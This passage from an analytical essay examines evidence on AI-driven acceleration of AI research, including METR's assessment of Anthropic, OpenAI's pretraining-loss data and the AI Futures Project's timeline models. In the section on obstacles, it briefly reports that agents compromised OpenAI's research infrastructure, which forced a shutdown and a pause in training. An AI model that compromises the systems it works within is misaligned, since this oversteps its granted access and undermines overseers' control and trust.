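The most direct evidence on that question at Anthropic comes from METR, an outside evaluator that the company gave access to internal information for *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarizes the findings. Since October 2025, Anthropic's models have improved about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a confidence interval of roughly 1.3 to 3 times. METR thought that AI's contribution to research probably explained most of the acceleration, and it saw no bottleneck that would stop progress from accelerating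 further.

The independent twofold estimate is more informative than the staff's fourfold estimate, but outsiders cannot fully check it. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most useful, saying it could help competitors. METR says much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

Another possible explanation for the doubling, from the blogger nostalgebraist, is that Anthropic began to benefit later than OpenAI from using reinforcement learning to train reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering. When OpenAI introduced these models in 2024, its progress roughly doubled in speed on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines scores on many benchmarks. Nobody credited coding agents with that increase, because they were still too weak. Anthropic's progress on the index sped up by a similar factor in late 2025.

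A new training method could raise the rate of progress once and leave it at the higher level, whereas AI that increasingly helps build its successors should keep raising it. On nostalgebraist's reading, Anthropic's progress has been roughly linear since the increase, which favors the training-method explanation, but the data points are few and noisy.

Google's figures on code have the same limits as Anthropic's and don't show how fast the models improve. Across the whole company, AI wrote 25% of new code in October 2024, 50% by the fall of 2025 and 75% in 2026, according to The Decoder's *Google says 75 percent of its new code is now written by AI*.

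In a November interview, Google DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the lab's growing capabilities, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). The term strictly means AI building its own successors, but the article uses it for AI that helps scientists design, train and debug those successors.

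Even if AI helps a great deal in this weaker sense, progress may not have sped up. If improvements are getting harder to find, a lab may need more and more help from AI just to maintain the same rate of progress. More frequent releases don't prove that progress has sped up, because a company can divide the same progress among more models.

METR's *How much has discovery accelerated?* (2026) examined the history of records in seven public competitions to make algorithms faster, including the CIFAR-10 speedrun, the chess program Stockfish and the training of a small language model. By August 2026 the rate of improvement had not clearly changed in any of them, although AI had contributed to records in two. This is surprising because these problems are scored automatically, and agents do well on scored tasks. But AI companies can spend far more on computing than hobbyists do and don't publish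 most of their improvements, so these records might not reflect faster progress inside the companies.

### The sudden fall in OpenAI's pretraining loss

OpenAI published a different kind of evidence in November 2026. In Pachocki (2026), *Perplexity and Intelligence*, the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, released its record of pretraining loss. This measures how well a model predicts text it has not seen, after the first stage of training and before any reinforcement learning. For a text of *N* tokens, the loss is

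$$L = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ln p(x_i \mid x_1,\dots,x_{i-1})$$

where *p* is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. A perfect predictor would have a loss of zero. Perplexity is *e<sup>L</sup>*, roughly the number of equally likely tokens among which the model is undecided.

The record covers 13 models since GPT-3.5, all tested on the same sample of OpenAI's own code. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), METR's analysis of the data, fits two straight lines to it. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, 7.1 times as fast. The annual decline in perplexity rose from about 2% to about 14%. At the new rate, OpenAI would need about seven months to match four years of progress at the old one. Under standard scaling laws, each further reduction in loss takes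 more computing power than the last, so one would have expected progress to slow.

This is the most dramatic sign of acceleration in the companies' data, but it doesn't show that AI was the cause. *gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026) points to more ordinary causes. OpenAI had struggled to scale up pretraining for about two years. Around March 2026 it finished a model code-named Spud, which its president said combined two years of research. If OpenAI solved its pretraining problems, applied the improvements its researchers had accumulated and then used computing power for which it had lacked a good training recipe, loss would have dropped quickly even without help from agents. The timing fits, since Spud appeared close to where METR's two lines meet.

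*OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Tenobrus of METR, who argues that a very large part of the acceleration in AI research seems to come from using computing power more efficiently, not just from having more of it. If OpenAI published the computing power behind each of the 13 models, outsiders could separate the effect of better methods from that of more computing power. They still wouldn't know whether people or agents had found the better methods.

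The size of the acceleration is also uncertain, because the second slope depends on results from only a few models. A model trained on more or better code could also improve on this sample without improving as much on other text.

Loss also misses much of recent progress. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had about the same pretraining loss but capability scores of 127 and 149, largely because of reinforcement learning. Conversely, *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (Techkoll, 2026) reports that OpenAI's loss broke sharply from its trend while two broader indices of capability, ECI and MCI, did not. METR tentatively suggests that models differ in how well they use longer output. If so, a lower loss might help less on tasks where models reason at length.

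Pachocki published the data because he wants AI companies to agree on limits based on loss and other measures, and to cross each one only once they can monitor their models well enough. Anthropic's chief science officer responded in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) by releasing the company's own loss curve, but warned that loss has drawbacks as a basis for limits, partly because it ignores reinforcement learning. Loss has the same drawback as a measure of automated research, since agents could be speeding up reinforcement learning without affecting loss.

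### Can engineering alone be enough?

Anthropic argues that AI can greatly accelerate AI research even if it never develops good research taste. Major new ideas, such as the Transformer architecture behind modern language models, arrive years apart. Between them, researchers mostly scale something up, see what breaks, fix it and try again, and agents are already good at most of this work. If choosing directions takes less than a tenth of the total effort and Claude does the rest, each researcher can direct far more work than before, a result Anthropic calls "compounding acceleration".

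Clark, who co-wrote Anthropic's piece, makes the same case in *Automating AI Research*, asking whether AI research is more like discovering general relativity or building with Lego. A program can even choose which settings to vary, as in neural architecture search, an older technique that tries many network designs. Clark concedes that AI would improve itself more slowly without new insights.

Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, provide some support for the view that progress depends more on engineering than on new ideas. They combined training recipes and public datasets from different years between 2019 and 2025, trained small models on each combination and compared the results. Better data had made training 12 times more efficient, while better models and training methods had made it only 3.7 times more efficient. Much of the work on data is collecting,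 extracting and filtering text, which seems closer to engineering than to developing new theory, but someone also has to decide what good data looks like. The study also doesn't measure the value of the Transformer, the field's most famous new idea, because it starts two years after the Transformer appeared.

The claim that progress compounds needs more justification than the rest of the argument. If people must still do 5% of the work, Amdahl's law limits the speedup to twentyfold, however good the agents become. That would be an enormous change, but research would stop accelerating once it reached the limit. To go further, AI has to take over part of the remaining 5%, or the research has to reduce the inputs it needs. The second doesn't require research taste. If a year of engineering halves the computing power that an experiment needs, the same chips can run twice as many experiments the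 following year.

Compute for experiments is the first obstacle to this. A researcher who directs twenty times as many projects with the same chips has a twentieth of the computing power for each. OpenAI calls compute a limiting factor that may become more important as others ease. In August, it restricted work on its Astra models because of security concerns. Over the next week, the computing power going to Astra fell by 59.2% in the workloads OpenAI analyzed, but other projects took up about 85% of the freed compute, which suggests that researchers already had plenty of other experiments waiting for chips.

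In *Updates from METR report* (2026), Tom Davidson, a researcher at Forethought, draws a more moderate conclusion from METR's assessment of Anthropic. Davidson argues that if additional AI labor has already doubled the pace of research, computing power can't be as strict a bottleneck as some economists believe, though it could still become one later, which Davidson always thought more plausible. This argument depends on AI labor having caused the doubling, which it didn't if nostalgebraist is right.

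Small experiments can't always substitute for large ones, because some methods bring large gains only at scale. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) gives a hypothetical example of a method that improves training efficiency by a factor of 1.1 in small runs and by a factor of 4 in runs 100,000 times larger. An agent testing it on small models might discard it. Davidson thinks this would slow a feedback loop only slightly, given how companies probably measure their progress, but asks them to publish the data that would settle the question.

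Human review is another obstacle. As Anthropic produced more code, checking it became a bottleneck, and Claude now also reviews every proposed change. In a retrospective test, this review would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on the website of Anthropic's chatbot. Anthropic also reports having far more ideas than it can pursue. Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026), a report drawing on conversations with ten of the company's researchers and engineers, identifies how to validate AI-generated ideas as the biggest question for science policy.

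Agents' behavior can also slow research. In July, OpenAI discovered that agents had compromised its research infrastructure. The company temporarily shut down the service that its training runs depended on and paused reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks. According to Kahn, Pachocki expects confidence in monitoring to increasingly limit AI progress. Faster agents don't remove this limit and may make it worse, since they give people more to monitor.

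Problem choice is the hardest obstacle to assess, because big ideas may contribute a lot even though they are rare. Training models to reason took OpenAI a great deal of engineering, but people also had to bet on that direction. OpenAI's progress on the Epoch index then roughly doubled in speed. A company whose agents had spent 2024 making ordinary pretraining more efficient might have made steady progress and missed the larger gain. Agents that can test thousands of variations could still find such a direction by chance, but in Epoch AI's experiment, agents recovered only a small part of the benefit of one recent training method.

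The argument is therefore most convincing for the next few years, at companies whose staff already know which directions to pursue. When engineering takes less work, they can test more of their ideas, and METR's twofold estimate is a plausible size for the effect so far. The argument is much less convincing as a claim that progress would keep accelerating without better research taste.

### Clark's forecast for 2028

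Clark nevertheless puts the chance of AI research without human involvement by the end of 2028 at more than 60%. By this he means an AI system powerful enough that it could plausibly build its own successor autonomously. He did not expect this in 2026, but thought a model smaller than the leading ones might train its successor from start to finish within a year or two.

The forecast relies mainly on public benchmarks, most of which test engineering. On SWE-Bench, where models try to fix real software bugs, scores rose from about 2% in late 2023 to 93.9% for Claude Mythos Preview. On MLE-Bench, a set of 75 data-science competitions, the best score rose from 16.9% in October 2024 to 64.4% in February 2026. Clark concludes that AI can already automate large parts of AI engineering, perhaps all of it, but says it is unclear how much of the rest of research AI can do.

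That uncertainty largely determines the forecast. Suppose there is a 95% chance that AI can do all the engineering by the end of 2028. A 60% forecast then requires about a 63% chance that AI will also have enough judgment by then, or won't need it. The benchmarks support the 95% figure much better than the 63% figure.

Clark saw only tentative signs of creativity. Mathematicians had tried a Gemini model on about 700 open problems and obtained 13 solutions, of which they considered one mildly interesting. Clark also took it as a slightly discouraging sign that AlphaGo's "Move 37", a brilliant and unexpected move in a 2016 game of Go, was still the standard example of machine insight. That evidence was out of date by September 2026, because an internal OpenAI model had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the most famous open questions in mathematics, as Friar reports. This weakens the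 objection to the forecast that AI lacks original ideas. It does less to answer doubts about taste, because the mathematicians who posed the problem had already decided that it was worth solving.

OpenAI's target of an automated AI researcher by March 2028 is similar to Clark's milestone but less demanding, because the company wants a system that works under human supervision. Clark's milestone requires only that a system could plausibly do the work without people, so a company could reach it while its staff still chose the experiments and approved the results. Since Kaplan and Pachocki both want people to stay involved, outsiders might have no clear way to tell when a company had reached the milestone.

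## AI 2027 and the AI Futures Model

Clark's forecast combines engineering and judgment in a single probability. The AI Futures Project models coding and research taste separately and estimates when AI will match people at each. The group has revised its dates several times since April 2025, and its explanations show which assumptions the dates depend on.

### The scenario of April 2025

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) is a scenario of how AI might develop at a fictional American company called OpenBrain. Lifland, a co-author, summarizes the plot in the AXRP podcast interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*. AI agents improve through 2025 and 2026, mainly at coding, and by early 2026 software progress with their help is 1.5 times as fast as it would be with people alone. In early 2027 they take over coding completely. AI then takes over the rest of research, and each generation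 speeds up work on the next. Within about a year of automating coding, the company has superintelligence, meaning AI much better than the best people at every cognitive task. AI Futures Project's *Our first project* calls this last phase an intelligence explosion and places it in late 2027.

The forecasters estimated the time between milestones by taking the time people would need to get from one to the next without help from the new AI, and dividing it by how much the AI would speed them up. In a rough example Lifland gave on AXRP, if people would need three years to get from a superhuman coder to a superhuman AI researcher, and the superhuman coder makes research five times as fast, the step takes about seven months.

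The year in the title was the single year the forecasters thought most likely, not their median. The median is later because AI might arrive a little earlier than expected but could also arrive decades later. Kokotajlo's median for the intelligence explosion had already moved from 2027 to 2028 by the time the scenario came out, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*. Other team members had later medians, and the post suggests reading the story as roughly an 80th-percentile fast scenario.

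### Coding first, then taste, then self-improvement

In December 2025, the AI Futures Project replaced AI 2027's separate forecasts with a single model. In the model's first stage, AI automates coding, ending with the automated coder. In the second, AI's research taste catches up with that of the best human researcher, which produces the superhuman AI researcher. In the third, AI improves itself without human researchers. In some simulations it reaches superintelligence within months, and in others progress stalls until the company developing it gets more computing power.

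The same equations govern all three stages. They measure an AI's capability by effective compute, the computing power used to train it multiplied by software efficiency. A software efficiency of 10 means a company needs a tenth of the computing power it once needed to train an equally capable model. More effective compute makes AI better at coding and taste. This speeds up research, which raises software efficiency further.

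The model runs this loop many times with different parameter values. With Lifland's values, it gave a 26% chance of going from the automated coder to superintelligence in less than a year and a 43% chance of doing so in less than three. Lifland's own estimates were higher, at 30% and 60%, mainly because the model leaves out the possibility that AI will also speed up chip design and production.

### How much faster coding helps

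Instead of Amdahl's law, the AI Futures Model uses a more flexible formula from economics, in which coding labor can partly make up for a shortage of chips. It calculates experiment throughput, the rate at which a company gets through experiments:

$$X = \left[\alpha\,(C^{\zeta})^{\rho} + (1-\alpha)\,(L^{\lambda})^{\rho}\right]^{1/\rho}$$

| Symbol | Meaning | Value |
|---|---|---|
| *X* | Experiment throughput, with 1 as the starting level | Calculated |
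| *C* | Experiment compute, with 1 as the starting level | Changes over time |
| *L* | Coding labor by people and AI together, with 1 as the starting level | Changes over time |
| *ζ* | Returns to more compute (below 1 means diminishing returns) | 0.65 |
| *λ* | Returns to more coders working in parallel | 0.5 |
| *ρ* | How easily labor and compute replace each other (1 is perfectly, and lower values mean less easily) | −0.155 |
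| *α* | Weight of compute relative to labor | 0.66 (assumed for the example below) |

Lifland told AXRP that unlimited coding labor would make research roughly 15 times as fast, and the assumed *α* of 0.66 was chosen to match that figure. When coding labor is unlimited and compute stays at 1, the formula's labor term vanishes and throughput reaches its ceiling of *α*<sup>1/*ρ*</sup>, which is about 15 for this *α*.

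Suppose coding labor grows tenfold while compute stays the same. Because coders working in parallel get in one another's way, ten times as many are worth only 10<sup>0.5</sup>, or 3.16, times as much. Throughput is then

$$X = \left[0.66 + 0.34 \times 3.16^{-0.155}\right]^{-1/0.155} \approx 1.45$$

Ten times as many coders would increase experiment throughput by only 45%. If the same coders instead worked ten times as fast, they wouldn't get in each other's way, and throughput would double. Ten times the compute with no extra labor would multiply throughput by 2.6, and ten times as much of both would multiply it by 4.0. Even a million times as many coders would multiply throughput by only about 5, far below the ceiling of 15.

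These results are lower than the guess in the 2025 takeoff forecast that a hundredfold speedup in coding would make research about five times as fast. The formula gives a research speedup of 3.4 times. The difference may be partly because a fixed formula can't account for people redesigning their experiments.

The figures are much less certain than the three decimal places of *ρ* suggest. The model's 90% interval for the ceiling runs from 2 to 201. *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* uses the same type of formula with an *α* of 0.5 and a *ρ* of −0.2, which puts the ceiling at 32, although its labor term includes all the thinking in research, not just coding. Economists have estimated how well labor replaces capital in factories, but it's unclear what those estimates imply for AI companies.

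To calculate *L*, the model divides coding into many tasks, of which AI can do a growing share. Extra work on one task does little to make up for a shortage on another, so a few tasks that still need people can limit the total. In the model, coding uplift therefore grows slowly at first and then very quickly as AI takes over the last tasks.

### What better taste adds

Taste enters the model as a simple multiplier on throughput:

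$$\text{research effort} = T \times X$$

If research taste (*T*) doubles, the company learns twice as much from the same experiments. A chip shortage doesn't weaken this effect, so the forecasters expect any very fast takeoff to come mainly from better taste, with coding mattering less and less.

The model gives the median researcher at an AI company a taste of 1 and the top researcher, defined as one in a thousand, a taste of 3.7. One in a thousand is about 3.1 standard deviations above the median. Taste rises exponentially in between, so for someone *z* standard deviations above the median,

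$$T(z) = 3.7^{\,z/3.1}$$

Each standard deviation therefore multiplies taste by about 1.5. The 3.7 figure is based mostly on surveys of people's impressions. A survey of 12 people somewhat supported the exponential shape within the human range, but that is a tiny sample for such an important assumption.

As AI improves, the model replaces every researcher whose taste is worse than the AI's and averages the result. An AI with a median researcher's taste raises the company's average taste by only about 12%, because the better half of the staff gain nothing from it. An AI that matches the top researcher raises the average about 3.4 times, so most of the benefit comes late, as AI passes the best researchers.

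Averaging researchers' taste probably undervalues excellent researchers, since one of them can set the direction for a hundred others. It also leaves out any benefit from people and AI correcting each other's judgment. The model's developers accept both points and had meant to try a different way of combining taste, but didn't get to it in time.

### When taste alone could sustain acceleration

Better taste leads to better AI, which has better taste still. Whether this loop speeds up depends on how quickly further improvements become harder to find. In the model, software efficiency *S* grows at the rate

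$$\frac{dS}{dt} = S^{1-\beta} \times T \times X$$

where a larger *β* means that improvements get harder to find more quickly. Suppose AI has taken over all research, coding and compute no longer change, and taste grows as *S<sup>m</sup>*. The proportional growth rate of software efficiency is then

$$\frac{1}{S}\frac{dS}{dt} \propto S^{\,m-\beta}$$

If *m* is greater than *β*, growth speeds up as software improves. The AI Futures Project calls this a taste-only singularity. If *m* is smaller, growth slows down.

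In the December model's median case, *m* is 0.248 and *β* is 0.315. Each doubling of software efficiency then improves taste by 19%, but keeping efficiency growing at the same rate takes 24% more research effort. Because taste improves slightly less than the required effort grows, each doubling of research speed takes about 1.2 times as long as the one before, compared with about 0.7 times in AI 2027. Successive doublings got faster in 38% of the new model's simulations, and in 17% they sped up at least as sharply as in AI 2027.

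A median on the slow side of the line doesn't rule out a fast takeoff, because in practice compute and coding would improve too. Modest parameter changes can also move a forecast across the line. In August 2026, early results from the P-Zero taste evaluation led Lifland to raise the estimated gap between median and top researchers from 3.7 to 4. Lifland also raised the slope of AI taste, a measure of how quickly AI moves up through the human range, from 2.1 to 2.3. Kokotajlo and Brendan Halstead, another of the group's forecasters, used even higher slopes.

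The table shows what these values would imply if everything else matched the December median case. In the model, *m* is proportional to the slope times the logarithm of the gap.

| Forecaster | Slope of AI taste | Top researcher's taste | Implied *m* | Length of each doubling relative to the last |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lifland, before August 2026 | 2.1 | 3.7 | 0.25 | 1.2 |
| Lifland, August 2026 | 2.3 | 4 | 0.29 | 1.07 |
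| Halstead, August 2026 | 2.69 | 4.35 | 0.36 | 0.92 |
| Kokotajlo, August 2026 | 3 | 4 | 0.38 | 0.89 |

On these rough figures, Lifland would expect improvements in taste to peter out on their own, while Halstead and Kokotajlo would expect them to accelerate. Current evidence is too weak to settle a difference this small. The forecasters originally estimated the slope from how quickly AI had moved through the human range in other skills, which may be a poor guide to taste. P-Zero measured taste directly, but only on tasks with a clear score.

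Extrapolating beyond the human range is even harder to justify. The model defines a superintelligent AI researcher as one whose lead over the top human is twice the top human's lead over the median. That puts it 9.3 standard deviations above the median, a level that about one person in 10<sup>20</sup> would reach if taste were normally distributed. The exponential formula gives such an AI a taste of 3.7<sup>3</sup>, or about 51, and raising the ratio between the top and median human from 3.7 to 4 increases this to 64. The model caps taste, which lowers these figures somewhat, but the cap is also a guess. Nobody knows whether research ideas 50 times as valuable as a typical researcher's exist.

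The model also makes taste depend on an AI's general capability. People acquire much of their taste by running experiments, and some of it becomes outdated as the field changes. If the same is true of AI, its taste can't improve much faster than experiments produce results for it to learn from, so slow experiments would limit taste as well as throughput.

### Three ways to date the automated coder

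All of this happens after the automated coder arrives, so the forecast also needs a date for that milestone. The December model relied on METR's time horizons. In August 2026, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) added methods based on coding uplift and on revenue.

The time-horizon method extends METR's trend until it reaches the horizon that an automated coder would need. The forecasters disagree about what that horizon is, and Kokotajlo wondered in December whether a one-month horizon would be enough or whether it would need to be 100 years. They also expect the trend to be superexponential, meaning each doubling takes less effective compute than the last. Lifland told AXRP that the original AI 2027 model assumed each doubling would be 10% shorter than the one before. Infinitely many such doublings take ten times as long as the first, so if the first took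 four months, the horizon would become infinite after 40 months. If each doubling were 1% shorter, this would take more than 33 years.

In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) objects that AI handles much shorter tasks inside AI companies than on METR's tests. At 80% reliability, Naam finds that horizons extrapolated from METR's data are 33 times as long as those OpenAI reports for its own work and 41 times as long as Google's. If the requirement refers to real work, a 33-fold gap would mean a delay of about 20 months at a doubling time of four months. A forecaster can allow for the gap by requiring a longer horizon on METR's tests, but this doesn't help if, as Naam also argues, horizons on real work are growing more slowly.

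Another method uses revenue instead of task length. The forecasters relate the leading AI company's annual revenue to the Epoch Capabilities Index and guess how much revenue would indicate an automated coder. So far, revenue has grown tenfold for every 15-point rise in the index, and models currently gain about 15 points a year. They expect revenue growth to slow soon, so they used a median of five to seven times a year. Revenue is easy to measure, but it also depends on prices, how much computing power a company sets aside for customers, and how many businesses are ready to use the product.

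AI Futures Project gives the most weight to coding uplift because the uplift an automated coder would provide is clearer than the time horizon or revenue it would have. However, uplift is hard to measure, and METR has struggled to run controlled studies because few engineers are now willing to work without AI.

### From 2x to 20x

Kokotajlo's version of the uplift method uses only three numbers: a current uplift of 2, meaning that engineers work twice as fast with AI; an uplift of 20 for an automated coder; and a doubling time of five months for uplift minus one. The method subtracts one because an uplift of 1 means AI doesn't help at all.

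If *u* is current uplift, *U* the uplift required and *d* the doubling time, the wait is

$$d \times \log_2\frac{U-1}{u-1} = 5 \times \log_2\frac{19}{1} \approx 21 \text{ months}$$

Counting from mid-August 2026, that gives May 2028. The result is sensitive to all three numbers:

| Assumption changed | Wait | Date |
|---|---|---|
| None | 21 months | May 2028 |
| Automated coder requires an uplift of 32, the full model's median | 25 months | September 2028 |
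| Uplift minus one doubles every 3.6 months | 15 months | November 2027 |
| Current uplift is 1.04, roughly Kokotajlo's lower bound | 44 months | April 2030 |

The doubling time is the weakest of the three. It draws on two surveys of Anthropic staff, in which reported uplift rose from 1.25 to 4 in seven months. At face value, that is a doubling time of about two months. Kokotajlo lengthened it, partly because Claude Mythos Preview, the newer model in the comparison, was ahead of Anthropic's long-term trend, and partly in deference to colleagues who thought uplift was growing more slowly. But the surveys covered different people. The 1.25 was a median among 30 of the heaviest Claude Code users, and the 4 was a geometric mean from a later survey.

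Kokotajlo argues that exaggeration by staff shouldn't affect the trend unless it has been getting worse. This holds if staff overstate the gain by the same factor each time, because the factor cancels out of the doubling time. But the exaggeration still affects the starting point. If the true gain is half of what Kokotajlo assumed, reaching the milestone takes one more doubling, which adds five months.

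A reader of the August update objected that an uplift of 20 doesn't show that AI can work without people. By Amdahl's law, engineers could be 20 times as fast while still doing 5% of the original work, and if nobody else can do that 5%, a company that laid them off would finish nothing. The full model addresses this by assuming that AI will eventually master every coding task, so that very high uplift and full automation arrive together. That assumption may be true, but the uplift trend doesn't establish it.

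All three methods gave similar dates for the automated coder. The forecasters found this somewhat encouraging, and Kokotajlo says he guessed the parameters without first working out the results. But the agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among three independent forecasts, because the same people chose the parameters and all three methods use the same projections of computing power and research. Lifland had also seen the results of the simple uplift calculation before choosing its parameters.

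### Revisions to the dates

The table shows predictions from the two forecasters who have taken part from the start. For forecasts made until August 2026, it gives the date by which each thought AI had a 50% chance of taking over coding.

| Forecast | Kokotajlo | Lifland | Main reason for the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 (superhuman coder) | 2028 | 2030 | |
| December 2025 (automated coder) | Late 2029 | 2032 | Corrections to the model |
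| April 2026 (automated coder) | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 | Faster progress than expected |
| August 2026 (automated coder) | Slightly earlier | Slightly earlier | New methods and evidence |
| November 2026 (superhuman AI researcher) | Likely in 2027 | Likely in 2027 | METR's assessment of Anthropic |

The first change was larger than it looks, because the group switched to an easier milestone and still expected it later. AI Futures Project compared its old and new models on the same milestone, the superhuman coder, and found that the date had moved about five years later, from January 2027 to December 2031. About two of those years came from reducing the modeled effect of AI on research before coding is fully automated.

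The old model wrongly assumed that if AI doubled the speed of research, software efficiency would keep growing twice as fast forever. Lifland told AXRP that even an AI that could speed up present-day research a millionfold would make almost no progress if algorithms were already close to their limit, because there would be little left to find. The old model also overestimated how much early AI helps, partly because of a programming bug. Lifland credits outside critics Peter Johnson and the blogger titotal with pointing out problems in the original forecast.

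Adding experiment compute to the model accounted for about another year of the delay, and slower projected growth in computing power and staff accounted for another. The fifth year came from updated parameters. Of that year, 0.6 years came from models' time horizons at 80% reliability growing more slowly than expected, which is the clearest effect of new evidence. Most of the delay came from fixing the model, so it did not show that AI progress had stalled.

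The forecasters' own medians moved less than the model's forecast, because Lifland in particular had distrusted the old version and had already forecast a later date than it gave. After news articles discussed the new forecasts, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) published a history of their views, *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*, to correct misunderstandings.

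The April 2026 revision was mostly due to new evidence. METR had tested new models and updated its method, and AI Futures Project shortened its estimate of the current doubling time from 5.5 months to 4 for Kokotajlo and 4.5 for Lifland. Kokotajlo, impressed by Claude Opus 4.6, also cut the time horizon an automated coder would need from three years to one, which was more a matter of judgment. At a steady four months per doubling, that change alone brings the date forward by about six months, a large part of a revision of roughly a year and a half.

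The August revision changed the method more than the dates. The revised model accounts for the time it takes to train a new AI before a company can benefit from better algorithms, which makes very fast takeoffs less likely. The forecasters also clarified that their dates assume AI development goes as fast as is technically possible, so the forecast would not be wrong if a milestone came late because governments or companies had chosen to slow down.

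The group has also compared actual progress with its scenario. In February 2026, *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) estimated that measurable progress was running at about 65% of the scenario's pace. By August the estimate was 70 to 90%. If progress continued at 75% of the scenario's pace, the automated coder would arrive in mid-2027, and at 60% it would arrive in early 2028. This method needs no theory of research taste or compute, but it assumes that being roughly on schedule so far is evidence about the much stranger events later in the scenario.

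### The November 2026 update

On November 10, less than three months after its August update, the group moved its forecasts much earlier. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all forecast that a superhuman AI researcher will probably arrive during 2027. Kokotajlo, the most aggressive of them, had previously given even odds of that happening before 2029. The group also put the chance that AI will be able to automate all white-collar work before 2028 at between 35% and 65%.

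Their main reason was METR's report estimating that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled in speed. METR guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the acceleration, and from this Lifland and colleagues calculated that AI alone had sped up progress by a factor of 1.7. That is five months ahead of the AI 2027 scenario. Even with Kokotajlo's parameters, the August model had given less than a 4% chance of that much acceleration by November.

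The throughput formula shows why the figure was so surprising. With the assumed *α* of 0.66 and fixed compute, raising throughput 1.7 times would require coders to work about 5.5 times as fast, or about 30 times as many coders. In August, Kokotajlo had estimated the speedup from AI at 2. Either coding had improved far more than the forecasters thought, or AI was already helping with taste, or compute limits research less than the formula implies, or AI caused less of the acceleration than METR guessed.

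Lifland and colleagues used several methods to turn the new evidence into dates for the superhuman AI researcher:

| Method | Date |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent growth of research taste in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Extend staff estimates of their AI-assisted productivity exponentially | Mid-2028 |
| Extend Anthropic's data on how far AI has automated its research tasks | Late 2027 |
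| Extend the growth in research speedup per point of the Epoch Capabilities Index | July or December 2027 |
| Keep only the simulations from the existing model that match the 1.7-fold speedup | February 2027 |

The last method, filtering the simulations, gives the earliest date and is the easiest to doubt. It assumes that the model's equations are right and looks for parameters that fit. But when an event happens that the model gave less than a 4% chance, either the parameters or the equations may be wrong. When the forecasters also required the simulations to match a speedup of 1.2 in May, the predicted date moved later. They reached no firm conclusion about why the model had been wrong, and they warn that they published quickly and may have made mistakes.

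The other methods don't need the full model, but they are not independent. Most of them extend trends at one company over a year or less, and METR's estimate is very uncertain. If Anthropic's acceleration was a one-time benefit from new training methods, as nostalgebraist suggested, extending it into 2027 would be a mistake.

Tadepalli at first largely endorsed METR's findings but came to think that people were changing their views too quickly (*I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, 2026). Tadepalli considers experiment compute a likely cause of the acceleration. METR had ruled out faster growth in training compute as a major cause, but chips for experiments are a separate input. In the throughput formula, a little over five times as much experiment compute would double throughput without any improvement in AI. But experiment compute was already growing before the acceleration, so only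 growth beyond the earlier trend could explain it.

Tadepalli also argues that faster AI research is not evidence that an AI that excels at such research will soon excel at everything else. Other fields may require data that AI companies can't easily collect. This criticism applies to the forecast for white-collar work but doesn't affect the predicted date of the superhuman AI researcher.

### Does coding have to come first?

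By definition, the superhuman AI researcher can't arrive before the automated coder. AI can still develop good research taste before it masters coding, but the model's stages reflect an expectation that taste will lag.

That expectation has weakened. With the parameters Kokotajlo used in December 2025, AI would match the research taste of a median researcher at an AI company around May 2030, when it would also be making coders about ten times as fast. In the median simulation that fits METR's estimate, AI had already reached that level of taste by September 2026. This date is inferred from the speed of progress rather than from a measurement of taste, but the P-Zero results also suggest that human-level taste is closer than expected on tasks with a score. Halstead concluded from the early P-Zero results that if human-level taste is closer than the group had assumed, human-level coding probably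 is too.

Coding and taste may be two ends of a single scale running from small tasks to large ones, in which case there is little point in asking which comes first. METR's simpler model, which doesn't separate them, fits this view. The tests of taste suggest that the division is in the wrong place for a different reason: models were much better at choosing experiments within a scored project than at choosing projects.

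The AI Futures Model represents both abilities with one number, *T*. If the difference between them lasts, no single value of *T* describes AI's taste. A high value would make the model forecast the superhuman AI researcher too early, because that milestone requires both abilities. With a low value, the model would understate how much AI already speeds up research once someone has chosen the goal, which is a large part of research.
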